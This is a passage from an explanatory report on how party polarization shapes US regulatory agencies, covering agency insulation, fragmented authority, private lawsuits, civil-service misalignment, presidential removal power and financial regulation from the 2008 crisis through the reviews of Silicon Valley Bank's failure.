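Insulated agencies are also harder to abolish. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, worries that if the agencies least subject to presidential direction are the ones that last, presidents will gradually lose the ability to manage the executive branch. For a technical risk, though, durability has a clear benefit, because an agency that expects to outlive the administration can plan research and inspections over many years. (Whether independent agencies actually perform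 better is a separate question.)

Insulating agencies from political control can make it harder for them to act together. The Regulatory Review describes how the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission declined to use a standard estimate of the harm from carbon dioxide emissions, although a group of executive agencies had endorsed it. Insulation can also affect how laws are written. *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts* used software to analyze state laws and found that legislatures wrote more detailed ones after reforms had made agencies more independent. Legislators have less control over independent agencies, so they give them more specific instructions.

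The Supreme Court has weakened the main form of insulation, legal limits on the president's power to fire regulators. In 2020 it ruled that the president could fire the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will, and in 2025 it let President Trump remove members of independent boards while their lawsuits continued.

### Dividing the work

In *Divided Government and the Fragmentation of American Law*, Farhang and Yaver (2016) studied how Congress divides responsibility for carrying out a law among different bodies. Their coders read about 24,000 pages of statutes from 1947 to 2008. The fragmentation index combines three counts for each law, which two imaginary laws on solvents can illustrate. Under the simple law, one official sets the limits, inspects factories and fines violators. Under the fragmented law, an environmental agency sets limits for outdoor air and a workplace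 agency sets them for factories. Both agencies may inspect the same plants, and either an appeals board inside the workplace agency or a federal court may impose fines.

| What the coders count | Simple law | Fragmented law |
|---|---|---|
| Officials and bodies with power to carry out the law | 1 | 4 |
| Separate agencies with some of that power | 1 | 2 |
| Cases where several bodies can do the same job under the same provisions | 0 | 2 |

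Farhang and Yaver found that divided government was strongly associated with fragmented power and helped drive the long rise in fragmentation after the war. Congress also fragmented power more when the majority was less sure of keeping control.

Shaffer (2020), in *Power in Text*, used software to analyze almost all federal laws from 1993 to 2014. It counted how often a law mentioned two bodies in the same section, assuming that both took part in the decision described there. Among the 18 percent of laws that a yearbook on Congress singled out as important, those passed under divided government were about 65 percent more complex than those passed under unified government. Among the rest there was no clear difference. Shaffer argues that a complicated structure takes a lot of work to design, so legislators bother only when their constituents care about the issue. An obscure technical law may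 therefore get a simple structure even when the parties are at odds, at least until the risk becomes well known.

Fragmentation can make regulation slower or safer, depending on how Congress divides authority among agencies. If four agencies must all approve a rule, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of agreeing within a year, there is a 41 percent chance that all four will. But if two agencies can each act alone, one may catch what the other misses. If each spots 70 percent of dangerous products and their mistakes are unrelated, 9 percent of those products get past both. That benefit can disappear if each agency relies on the other. If both cut back their inspections until they spot only 40 percent, 36 percent get through, more than the 30 percent that a single diligent agency would miss.

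Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova used companies' annual reports to estimate which regulatory topics affect each company, then estimated how widely each topic is spread across agencies. Companies that faced more fragmented regulation had higher costs, lower productivity and slower growth, and fewer new firms entered their industries. The study compared companies within the same industry and year, which removes some alternative explanations, but it didn't measure whether fragmented regulation prevented more harm.

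### Lawsuits as insurance

A president can tell an agency to enforce the law less strictly against an industry, but can't give that order to private plaintiffs. Congress can therefore guard against a president who won't enforce a statute by adding a private right of action, which lets private parties sue to enforce it. Congress can encourage these suits by entitling plaintiffs who win to damages and lawyers' fees. Farhang found that the number of regulatory commands with a private right of action rose steeply after the late 1960s, and that they made up 30 percent of all commands in the significant regulatory laws of 2003–2008.

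Congress rarely used private lawsuits to replace an agency. When it let private parties sue, 87 percent of the time it also gave an agency power to make rules, impose sanctions or decide cases. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970, for example, combined agency rules with "citizen suits". The effect of these lawsuits depends on who runs the agency. They help leaders who want strict enforcement but lack money, and they frustrate leaders who want to avoid enforcement, because plaintiffs can bring the cases the agency drops.

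Private lawsuits let enforcement of rules on a new technology continue under an administration that opposes it. But judges are rarely experts in the subject, and hundreds of them decide separate cases on whatever evidence the two sides present. Private plaintiffs also usually need an injury to sue over, so lawsuits work better for frequent, visible harms than for rare disasters.

Congress seems to anticipate that judges may lack expertise. In *Legislating for Litigation* (2018), Farhang found that the parts of statutes that relied heavily on lawsuits got more than twice as much attention in hearings and were about twice as detailed as other parts. Congress was also more likely to require agency rules for those parts. This gives judges better guidance, but the extra detail, like a benzene limit in the statute, is hard to update because Congress must amend the law.

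Support for private lawsuits used to come mainly from Democrats. By 2015–2018, after years of distrusting President Obama to enforce laws on subjects such as immigration and abortion, Republicans in Congress backed bills that rewarded successful plaintiffs about as often as Democrats did. But Republicans remained much more likely to oppose such suits against businesses, where most technical risks arise.

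### Why nobody knows the net effect

Farhang thinks it is probably impossible to work out how constraining agencies and fragmenting their power has affected policy overall. One reason is that Congress uses these designs most on important laws when the parties distrust each other, and such laws would be hard to carry out under any design. If fragmented regulation goes with more accidents, the design may be at fault, or Congress may have fragmented power over the subjects that were already the most dangerous and disputed.

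The effects of these designs are also hard to separate, because a single statute may contain a detailed standard, two competing agencies and a right to sue. Fragmentation scores add to the difficulty, because agencies that must wait for each other can get the same score as agencies that back each other up. A right to sue matters most when the agency is unwilling to act, so its value changes with each administration.

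### Divided government or polarization

Most of these studies compare divided with unified government, so they measure polarization only indirectly. Divided government can occur without strong polarization, as when President Eisenhower faced a Democratic Congress for six years while the parties overlapped heavily. Epstein and O'Halloran's sample of laws ends in 1992, so their estimate comes mostly from decades when the parties were much closer than they are now. Divided government also became more common as polarization grew. By Farhang's count, it existed 20 percent of the time from 1900 to 1968 and 69 percent of the time from Nixon through Trump's first term. A long-run rise in private lawsuits or fragmentation could therefore come from either divided government or polarization.

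Two findings bear more directly on polarization. Farhang linked private enforcement to the ideological distance between Congress and the president as well as to divided government. Shaffer found that laws proposed by members with more extreme voting records had more complex structures, even after controlling for divided government. Shaffer's finding concerns individual sponsors, so it is only indirect evidence about the gap between the parties.

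In theory, polarization should make legislators more eager to limit the president's control of regulators but less able to do so, because a bill needs votes from the president's party to pass the Senate. Polarization could also affect design under unified government, because when the parties are far apart and evenly matched, a majority knows that a hostile president may soon run whatever it creates. Democrats controlled the White House and both chambers when they created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, yet they gave it funding outside the annual budget process and a director whom the president couldn't fire without cause. This case fits Farhang and Yaver's finding about insecure majorities. If polarization does affect design under unified government, studies that use unified government as the baseline for legislators' trust in the president would understate how much polarization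 changes the design of regulators.

These findings should apply best to other systems that elect the executive separately from the legislature. In American states, legislatures delegate more to the governor under unified government, a pattern that also appears in the software analysis of state laws. A parliamentary majority chooses the ministers who carry out its laws, so it has less reason to distrust them. According to the student notes on Huber and Shipan's book, European labor laws contain even less procedural language than American statutes. But a parliamentary majority that expects to lose the next election has the same reason the Democrats had in 2010 to protect its regulators from its successors.

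## What party conflict does inside regulatory agencies

Career civil servants do most of the work at a regulator, whatever structure Congress gives it, and stay from one administration to the next. The president's appointees make up about 0.1 percent of the federal workforce, so an election can change an agency's goals while leaving almost all its staff in place. Staff may then work less well for leaders they disagree with, top jobs may stay empty, experts may leave, and one administration may undo the work of the last.

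### Staff who disagree with the president

Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2021), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, linked federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration files to identify the party leanings of more than a million employees. Political appointees were about 50 percentage points more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president than under a Republican one. The party mix of career staff barely changed with the presidency. About half were Democrats throughout, while the Republican share fell from 32 to 26 percent and the share of independents rose. Every new president therefore inherits many employees from the other party, and Republican presidents inherit more of them.

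Spenkuch and colleagues tested whether this misalignment affects the work by following about 7,200 procurement officers, who award and monitor government contracts. A Republican officer was aligned with the president under George W. Bush, misaligned under Obama and aligned again under Trump. Comparing the same officer's contracts across those periods rules out the influence of fixed traits such as talent. Contracts went further over budget in the misaligned years, even compared with those of other officers in the same department and year. The extra cost was about 1 percent of a contract's initial value, or 8 percent of the average overrun. On a $10 million contract, that means an overrun of about $1.35 million instead of $1.25 million. In the version that Spenkuch, Teso and Xu published in 2023, misaligned officers' contracts also had longer delays.

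The size and planned length of contracts did not change with officers' alignment, so managers probably weren't giving misaligned officers harder contracts. Spenkuch and colleagues also found no change in pay or career incentives. A repeated survey of civil servants points to a simpler explanation, that people put in less effort when they don't share the administration's goals. The researchers call this a morale effect and describe the evidence for it as suggestive.

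Procurement differs from rulemaking, so the result could overstate or understate the effect of misalignment at a regulator. An officer handles particular contracts, whereas a rule passes through scientists, economists, lawyers and White House reviewers, so one person's low morale probably matters less in rulemaking. But most contracts have little to do with party politics, while a limit on power-plant emissions may be the reason an employee joined the agency, so misalignment could easily affect work on the limit more than work on a building repair. The records also omit the names of employees at the Defense Department, the government's largest buyer. And because the 8 percent is an average for the whole period, it doesn't show whether the effect grew as the parties moved apart.

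### Slower rules

In *Divided Agencies*, a study of rulemaking, Feinstein and Wood estimated the views of agency heads and career staff from their campaign donations, on a scale where the average donor is 0 and higher numbers are more conservative. The median agency head scored −0.97 under Democratic presidents and 0.87 under Republicans, and the median career employee scored −0.56. Staff thus lean left, but they are usually closer to the middle than their agency heads. Even at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the typical career employee was well to the right of the Democratic administrators. These scores cover only employees who donated to candidates, and those who didn't may be less partisan.

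The researchers then compared agencies where leaders and staff were relatively close (the 25th percentile of the gap) with agencies where they were far apart (the 75th percentile). The divided agencies took about 37.5 days longer to finalize a proposed rule. They were more willing to consider comments that arrived after the deadline, and their rules were shorter. In two of three statistical models, they also issued fewer rules. However, their proposed rules were no less likely to become final, and about 84 percent did.

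Feinstein and Wood think that appointees who distrust their staff take extra time to hear from outside allies. Civil servants could also be stalling in the hope that the politics will change, but the researchers consider this less likely, partly because a five-week delay is too short for much to change. That estimate may be too low. Their own models imply that a gap one point wider makes the process about 17 percent longer, which is about three months for the average proposed rule, which took 19 months to resolve. The steady completion rate is better evidence against sabotage, because staff who wanted to kill rules were evidently not succeeding.

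The delay was concentrated in agencies whose heads were more conservative than their staff. Some of those heads wanted fewer rules, so a slow process may have suited them. A late rule on a dangerous product leaves the same gap in public protection whether or not the agency head planned the delay.

### How the damage builds over a term

Krause and Lewis (2024), in *Reconsidering the Politics-Administration Divide*, studied 139 agencies from 2002 to 2022. They combined dozens of indicators, including audit reports and staff surveys, into a performance score meant to capture competence that politicians of both parties would recognize, even if they disliked the law the agency was carrying out. An agency counts as misaligned if federal executives regard it as liberal and the president is a Republican, or if they regard it as conservative and the president is a Democrat.

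The table gives the difference in performance between misaligned and aligned agencies in each year of a president's first term, calculated from their estimates. The unit is one standard deviation of an agency's own performance over time, and a negative number means misaligned agencies did worse.

| Year of first term | Misaligned agencies compared with aligned ones |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.14 |
| 2 | −0.01 |
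| 3 | −0.18 |
| 4 | −0.32 |

In the first year, a newly misaligned agency still benefits from four or eight years under a friendlier president. The gap then opens as new appointees arrive and make changes. Krause and Lewis describe the total effect as about one standard deviation, but that figure is the sum of the changes since year 1 for each of the three later years. The gap in any single year is much smaller. It averages about 0.11 over the term, and they could not rule out an average of zero.

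The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows how a president can weaken an agency without cutting its budget. In November 2017, Trump put the bureau under Mick Mulvaney, who as a member of Congress had wanted to abolish it. Its funding hardly changed, but Mulvaney's team dropped investigations, eliminated offices and added layers of review, and the bureau produced far less. Its performance score peaked in 2016 and fell in Trump's second year.

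Krause and Lewis's index mixes two problems. Some misaligned agencies perform badly because their staff struggle to adapt to new goals, and others because the president wants them to do less. Better management could reduce the first problem, but only an election or a court can do much about the second.

### Vacancies and turnover at the top

A president needs thousands of appointees, and they are harder to recruit for an agency whose outlook differs from the president's. Democratic presidents, for example, can recruit Labor Department appointees from unions, while Republicans usually have to look elsewhere and may end up with people who know the agency less well. Krause and Lewis write that after the 2016 election, thousands of Obama's appointees and career professionals left, the new administration was slow to fill executive positions, and many agencies didn't know what the president wanted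 from them.

The effect on performance is hard to isolate. Agencies that neither party regards as an ally or an opponent also scored about 0.2 standard deviations lower in years 2 and 3 of a first term than in year 1, then recovered in year 4. Krause and Lewis suggest that disruption among leaders may explain the dip. Because the dip appears in agencies outside the party conflict, some of it comes with any change of president, even without polarization.

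A study by Alexander Bolton and colleagues, which Spenkuch and colleagues describe, found that more of the most senior civil servants also left in the first year of a new administration, especially from departments whose staff held views far from the president's. Career senior executives are less than 1 percent of the civil service, so their departures barely affect total turnover, but they include the people who know how the agency's last big rule survived in court.

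If the law requires three of a commission's five members to be present for a decision, three vacancies stop it from deciding anything, however good the staff are. A Senate majority that opposes the president can keep those seats empty by refusing to confirm nominees.

### The loss of expertise

In 2019 the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, announced that it would move its headquarters from Washington to Grand Junction, Colorado. Many employees retired or found other jobs instead of moving. Headquarters lost 34 percent of its employees with more than 25 years of experience, according to *Bureaucratic autonomy and the policymaking capacity of United States agencies, 1998–2021* (Bednar, 2023). Staff told reporters that the agency then struggled to evaluate regulatory proposals and that policy work slowed.

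When an agency loses experienced staff, the loss outlasts the administration that caused it. A new president can replace the agency's leaders in months but cannot hire people with 25 years of experience there. Expertise is therefore easier to destroy than to rebuild, even if the two parties hold the presidency equally often.

Bednar built a yearly capacity score for 261 agencies from more than 190 million personnel records. The score covers the number of employees who make policy, their share of the agency's workforce, and their education, experience and pay. Agencies with more legal independence from the president scored higher, which supports the theory that experts prefer to work and develop their skills where politicians interfere less.

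The comparison favors independent agencies for two reasons that have little to do with interference. Congress lets several independent financial regulators pay more than the ordinary federal scale, and pay is part of the score. A commission that mainly writes rules will also have a larger share of policy staff than a department that runs hospitals. Krause and Lewis, who measured performance instead of capacity, found independent agencies no better or worse than others. Both results can be true, since an agency that could do more does not necessarily do so.

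Presidents who want to deregulate also need agency capacity, since a repeal is itself a rule. In later work on rulemaking, Bednar found that tight presidential control did not make up for low capacity. An administration that drives out experienced staff to end resistance can lose the people it needs to write a repeal that holds up in court.

The Trump administration has since tried a larger move at the Agriculture Department. In October 2026 a judge blocked the department from relocating about 2,600 employees while a lawsuit continues (Heckman 2026, *A judge just put USDA's employee relocation plans on ice*).

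### Policy reversal

The donation scores suggest how far an agency's direction can swing. A typical Democratic agency head and a typical Republican one are about 1.8 points apart, while the staff below them change slowly. Obama's EPA issued the Clean Power Plan, which limited carbon emissions from power plants, and Trump's EPA repealed it in 2019. Such a repeal takes a full rulemaking, but leaders can make other changes in days. New presidents routinely freeze their predecessors' unfinished rules, and an agency head can tell staff to drop cases.

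Firms can see this coming. Suppose a filter costs a factory $5 million, and the fine for not having one is $1 million a year for the ten years that the rule is due to last. If the rule is certain to last, the factory saves money by buying the filter. Now suppose that the rule takes effect two years before an election and the other party might repeal it. A factory that waits pays $2 million in fines, then buys the filter only if the rule survives. With a filter cost c, a yearly fine f, t years until the election and a probability p of repeal, waiting is cheaper on average if

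$$p > \frac{f\,t}{c}$$

Here the threshold is 40 percent. If the agency takes a year longer to finish the rule, only one year remains before the election and the threshold falls to 20 percent. Delay therefore makes reversal more damaging, because it gives firms less reason to comply in the meantime. Polarization raises p, the probability of repeal, because repeal becomes more likely as the parties disagree more about a rule. Higher fines would offset this, but Congress often caps them.

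Until 2024, agencies could also reverse course by reinterpreting a statute. Under the Chevron doctrine, from a 1984 Supreme Court case, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, even if the agency had read it differently under the last president. The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright*, although judges must still respect discretion that Congress has clearly given to an agency. The majority cited the instability of shifting interpretations as one reason.

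The ruling should reduce swings in regulation between administrations, which helps firms that need to plan. But it does this by narrowing the range of rules agencies can issue. If a court decides that a statute never covered a new technology, no later administration can extend the statute to it.

### Commissioners the president can fire

Commissions were supposed to limit policy reversals. Their members serve fixed, staggered terms, so a new president has to wait for vacancies to appoint new ones. In March 2025, President Trump fired the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law. The statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he cited none of these grounds.

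In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that protecting FTC commissioners from removal at will was unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises it on his behalf. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), it will probably affect dozens of commissions that issue binding rules or bring cases, although the Court formally ruled only on the FTC. The Federal Reserve is an exception, because the Court upheld the protections for its governors on the same day.

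Most commissions are balanced between the parties, with the president's party holding a bare majority. In an earlier article, Brian Feinstein and the legal scholar Daniel Hemel found that partisan balance rules have more effect now that the parties have sorted ideologically. Presidents used to fill the other party's seats with people who largely agreed with them, but such people have become harder to find. Polarization therefore made these commissions more ideologically mixed, at least until the firings. A balance rule limits how many seats one party may hold but doesn't force a president to fill the rest. For example, the FTC had two Republicans left after its Democrats were fired.

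Congress could respond by requiring a minimum number of members for any decision, or a supermajority vote that needs at least one commissioner from the other party. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules might stop an agency from acting quickly or at all. In a polarized country, a supermajority rule would let the minority party block a commission's decisions, as it can block legislation in the Senate.

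Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, raised the concern that Congress might never have given these commissions so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. To take the power back, Congress would probably have to override a veto, which gridlock makes harder. So the commissions keep powers that Congress granted on the understanding that they would be independent, and the president now controls how they use them.

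### Easier firing and fewer staff

The second Trump administration has also made some career staff easier to fire. A White House order of June 3, 2026, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, moves a list of policy positions into a new category whose employees lack the usual procedures for contesting a dismissal. The jobs remain career jobs that agencies are supposed to fill on merit. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, counts more than 4,800 positions with about 8,000 employees. Most are senior managers, but the list also includes epidemiologists and physicians at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Agencies had earlier suggested about 50,000 positions, and Bednar expects more transfers if the order survives in court.

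The administration argues that voters elect a president to carry out a program and that senior staff must answer for how they do it. The White House reports that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct. The rule behind the order also includes the president's conclusion that "policy resistance is a significant problem", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*.

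The measured evidence of resistance is weaker than that. Divided agencies finish the same share of their proposed rules as others, and the misaligned procurement officers added about 1 percent to a contract's cost. These studies would miss some kinds of resistance. Spenkuch and colleagues mention EPA employees who leaked information or refused to cooperate with Trump's rollbacks in his first term. They still caution against using their results to argue for weaker job protection, because they measured one drawback of protecting civil servants and none of the benefits.

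The administration has also fired career staff directly, claiming that the president's constitutional powers override civil-service law. In October 2026, federal judge Jesse Furman rejected that claim (Wagner 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). A federal appeals court had agreed in June to hear a similar case with all of its judges, which it rarely does. *Slaughter* did not settle how far the president's removal power extends below the heads of agencies.

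Hundreds of thousands of employees have left the government since January 2025 through retirement, resignation or removal, according to FindLaw. That figure doesn't separate departures caused by policy from those that would have happened anyway. It also doesn't show how many toxicologists or bank examiners left, which matters more for regulatory capacity than the total.

### Polarization or one administration?

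The timing suggests that polarization alone did not cause the changes of 2025 and 2026. The parties moved steadily apart between 1997 and early 2019, yet Spenkuch and colleagues found almost no political turnover in the career service in those years, under two Democratic and two Republican presidents. Budgets were also stable. Trump's first administration proposed cutting the EPA's budget by 31 percent, and Congress largely ignored the proposal. If polarization were enough to weaken the civil service, some of the damage should have appeared in those two decades. In 2025, by contrast, a president chose to use powers, some of them legally untested, that his predecessors had not used.

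Polarization probably made that choice easier. Staff who lean toward the other party look more like opponents when the parties are far apart. Members of Congress from the president's party also have less reason to defend an agency that their voters dislike, and the opposition rarely has the votes to protect it alone. The civil-service rules have also changed with the presidency. Trump created an earlier version of the new category in 2020, Biden revoked it, and Trump revived it on his first day back in office.

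The Supreme Court had been narrowing *Humphrey's Executor* since at least 2010, on a theory of presidential power that doesn't depend on party polarization. The ruling will outlast the administration that won it, and a Democratic president will be able to fire Republican commissioners just as freely.

Party conflict ordinarily does fairly modest harm inside agencies. Contracts cost slightly more, rules arrive weeks or months late, and a performance gap opens late in a term. The losses since 2025 could be much larger, but they come from one administration, and there is not yet another to compare it with. The next Democratic administration will provide a better test. If it also purges staff it distrusts, party conflict will be a more convincing explanation than the choices of one president.

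The morale finding should apply in any country where a permanent civil service works for alternating governments, though the effect may be weaker under coalitions, where the new government often includes a party from the old one. The results on appointees and firings depend more on American institutions. Where ministers bring in only a few advisers and can't dismiss career officials, an incoming party has fewer ways to disrupt a regulator, but it still has to work with staff who may not share its goals.

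## Financial regulation since the 2008 crisis

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress passed a strict banking law, and agencies spent years turning it into rules. Congress and the regulators then loosened some of those rules, and in the spring of 2023 three large banks failed within two months. Polarization could explain each stage, but so could lobbying by the banks or the difficulty of the subject.

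### The rescue and the Dodd-Frank Act

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, and President Bush's administration soon asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad assets from banks. The House rejected the bill on September 29 by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones share index fell 7 percent that day. The Senate passed a revised version two days later. The House passed it on October 3 with 58 more votes in favor than the first time, and Bush signed it the same day.

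Party polarization is a poor explanation for the House's initial rejection of the 2008 bank bailout. A Republican president requested the bailout, but 133 House Republicans and 95 Democrats voted against it, and most of the votes in favor came from Democrats. Members of both parties disliked spending public money on banks five weeks before an election.

New rules for the banks took much longer. President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on July 21, 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed, and almost every Republican in Congress voted against it. The table compares that vote with the votes on the rescue and on two later financial laws.

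| Law | House Democrats in favor | House Republicans in favor | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank rescue, 2008 | 172 of 235 | 91 of 199 | 74–25 |
| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | 234 of 253 | 3 of 176 | 60–39 |
| Higher threshold for strict supervision, 2018 | 33 of 191 | 225 of 226 | 67–31 |
| Stablecoin law, 2025 | 102 of 212 | 206 of 218 | 68–30 |

The Senate vote on Dodd-Frank is close to a textbook case of pivotal politics. Democrats and their allies held 58 seats by then, and one of them opposed the bill because he thought it was too weak, so supporters needed three Republicans to reach 60 votes. One of the three, Scott Brown, objected to a $19 billion levy on large financial firms, and negotiators dropped it.

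Polarization can't be the whole reason for such a partisan vote. In 2002, when the parties were already far apart, Congress passed a major auditing law in response to the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, with three votes against in the House and none in the Senate.

The other three laws in the table passed with bipartisan votes, and the industry concerned wanted each of them. Large banks, by contrast, fought much of Dodd-Frank. Four laws are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a polarized Congress can still regulate finance when firms ask for it. Congress has much more trouble imposing costs that firms resist, because one party can then side with the firms.

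### Late rules and many regulators

Dodd-Frank left most of the detail to federal agencies. Copeland (2010), in *Rulemaking Requirements and Authorities in the Dodd-Frank Act*, found more than 300 provisions that required or permitted agencies to write rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, used a narrower definition in *Financial Regulatory Reform* (2013) and counted 236. Of these, 157 had deadlines. By December 2012, 134 of the deadlines had passed, and regulators had missed 119 of them, or 89 percent.

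Regulators told GAO that the rules were complex, depended on one another and required a lot of coordination, and that they had put getting the rules right ahead of meeting tight deadlines. The history of the Volcker rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit, supports this explanation, though agencies have an interest in describing their delays this way. The draft rule contained more than 750 questions for the public and drew over 19,000 comment letters. Five agencies wrote the rule together and finished it in December 2013, more than two years late.

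Rulemaking was also delayed in Europe. Officials at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most of the market in swaps (contracts that let firms trade financial risks), told GAO that they had reopened the comment period on one rule partly to let European regulators catch up.

Seven federal regulators shared most of the rulemaking, and a later review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that they had coordinated on 34 of the 54 rulemakings it examined. Dodd-Frank left this fragmented structure largely in place. Party conflict is only part of the reason, because congressional committees also protect the agencies they oversee. For example, the agriculture committees oversee the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) because futures began with crops, and they would lose influence over a rich industry if the CFTC merged with the Securities and Exchange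 Commission (SEC).

Indicators in GAO's *Dodd-Frank Regulations* (2016) suggested that large banks had become bigger but less vulnerable, though GAO cautioned that the Dodd-Frank Act might not be the cause. About a quarter of the provisions on GAO's list still lacked final rules in December 2016, a month before a president who opposed the act took office. The delays probably had little to do with polarization, but polarization made them more harmful.

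The Financial Stability Oversight Council was supposed to fix a gap that the crisis had exposed. Each regulator watched only its own firms, so no agency was responsible for dangers to the whole system, such as one that passed from insurers to banks. The council brings the heads of the regulators together under the Treasury secretary. It can place a large nonbank financial firm under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the firm's collapse could spread through the financial system.

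The Financial Stability Oversight Council designated four nonbank firms as systemically important in 2013 and 2014. One of them, the insurer MetLife, persuaded a court to overturn its designation in 2016. The council released General Electric's finance arm the same year, after the company had sold off much of the business, and released the other two under President Trump, the last in October 2018. The Treasury secretary, who chairs the council, changes with the president, which makes the council a weak safeguard against a risk that takes ten years to build.

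### The 2018 law

Dodd-Frank required stricter standards for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which standards to keep for companies with between $100 billion and $250 billion.

Every state has banks that wanted regulatory relief, and several Democratic senators who voted for it faced re-election that year in states Trump had won. Even Barney Frank, the former congressman whose name is on the 2010 act, had called the $50 billion threshold too low. He sat on the board of Signature Bank, which failed in 2023.

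Congress loosened the statute with votes from both parties, but the Federal Reserve's board then split along party lines over how far to go. Its 2019 rule carrying out the law, which sorted large banks into four categories, passed four to one, with the board's only Democrat, Lael Brainard, opposed.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. Managers expected withdrawals of another $100 billion the next day, and California regulators closed the bank that morning.

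Michael Barr, whom President Biden had appointed as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review that appeared seven weeks later. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* first blame the bank's managers, then fault supervisors for failing to see how vulnerable the bank was and for acting too slowly on the problems they did see. The last finding is that the 2018 law, the 2019 rule and a softer attitude to supervision had hindered supervisors.

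Staff at the Federal Reserve also estimated how the bank would have fared if the rules hadn't changed.

| | Rules in force | Without the 2018–19 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard liquidity ratio, February 2023 | Did not yet apply | 83 percent of the required level |
| Main capital ratio, end of 2022 | 12.1 percent | 10.4 percent |
| First stress test by the Federal Reserve | 2024 | 2020 |

The liquidity ratio compares a bank's cash and easily sold assets with the cash that might flow out in a bad month. To comply, Silicon Valley Bank would have needed about $14 billion more of those assets. They alone would not have stopped the run, because depositors withdrew or were about to withdraw ten times that amount over two days. The bank's adjusted capital ratio was still well above the legal minimum, partly because even the old rules ignored losses on bonds that a bank planned to hold to maturity.

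The old rules might have helped more by changing the bank's behavior. Annual stress tests starting in 2020 could have alerted its managers and examiners earlier, and the bank might have held different assets. It might also have kept its foreign business small to stay below the relevant threshold. The reviewers concluded that stricter requirements would probably have made the bank more resilient but might not have saved it.

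The bank had 31 open supervisory findings at the end of 2022, according to the Federal Reserve. In three successive annual examinations, examiners noted weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk, but they didn't issue a formal finding on those weaknesses until November 2022.

Staff told the reviewers that from 2018 to 2021 they had felt pressure to reduce burdens on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Between 2016 and 2022, the Federal Reserve's supervision headcount fell by 3 percent while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent, according to Insurance Journal's *Fed Plans Broad Revamp of Bank Oversight After SVB Failure* (2023). That is about 29 percent fewer supervision staff per dollar of assets.

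### Two explanations of one failure

Critics disputed the Federal Reserve's review almost at once. In testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness affiliated with the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, called it "selective and incomplete". The Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) focused on supervision, finding that examiners had not changed their methods as the bank grew and did not downgrade its ratings until August 2022. Citing that report, the law firm Davis Polk argued that stricter rules for larger banks would be a serious mistake if staff had merely misunderstood how the 2018 law applied to banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets.

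Barr gave up the vice chairmanship in February 2025 to avoid a legal fight over whether Trump could remove him. His successor, Michelle Bowman, who had voted for the 2019 rule, hired the consulting firm Starling to investigate the failure again. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes Barr's review as rushed and limited in scope, and presents the new review as an effort to learn without assigning blame.

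Senators Elizabeth Warren, Bernie Sanders and Richard Blumenthal, by contrast, asked in a February letter whether the review was meant to shift blame away from deregulation (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). A second letter, posted in June, cited the firm's apparent ties to Randal Quarles, the Trump appointee who had designed the 2019 changes (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The lead investigator promised "facts, not politics", but others doubted it, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*.

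In September, Bowman (2026) announced the first results of an outside firm's review of Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB's) failure in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*. The firm attributed the failure to a "culture of risk aversion" among supervisory staff and unclear responsibility for decisions, not to deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. These results reassess three earlier government reviews, and the firm has yet to present its new evidence, as Campbell's *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* notes.

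Both reviews found that examiners were slow to act on what they knew, so they agree more than the debate about them suggests. Barr's team attributed the slowness partly to instructions from leaders, while Starling attributed it to habits among the staff. Both explanations could be true, since examiners may well become cautious when their leaders keep asking for more evidence.

But the remedies differ, and the choice has changed with the party in charge. Barr wanted tougher rules. Bowman told Congress in November that the new review was informing a restructuring of supervision, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026). Regulatory capacity includes revising rules after a failure, and more than three years after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve has revised its account of what went wrong.

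### Who knows enough to write the rules

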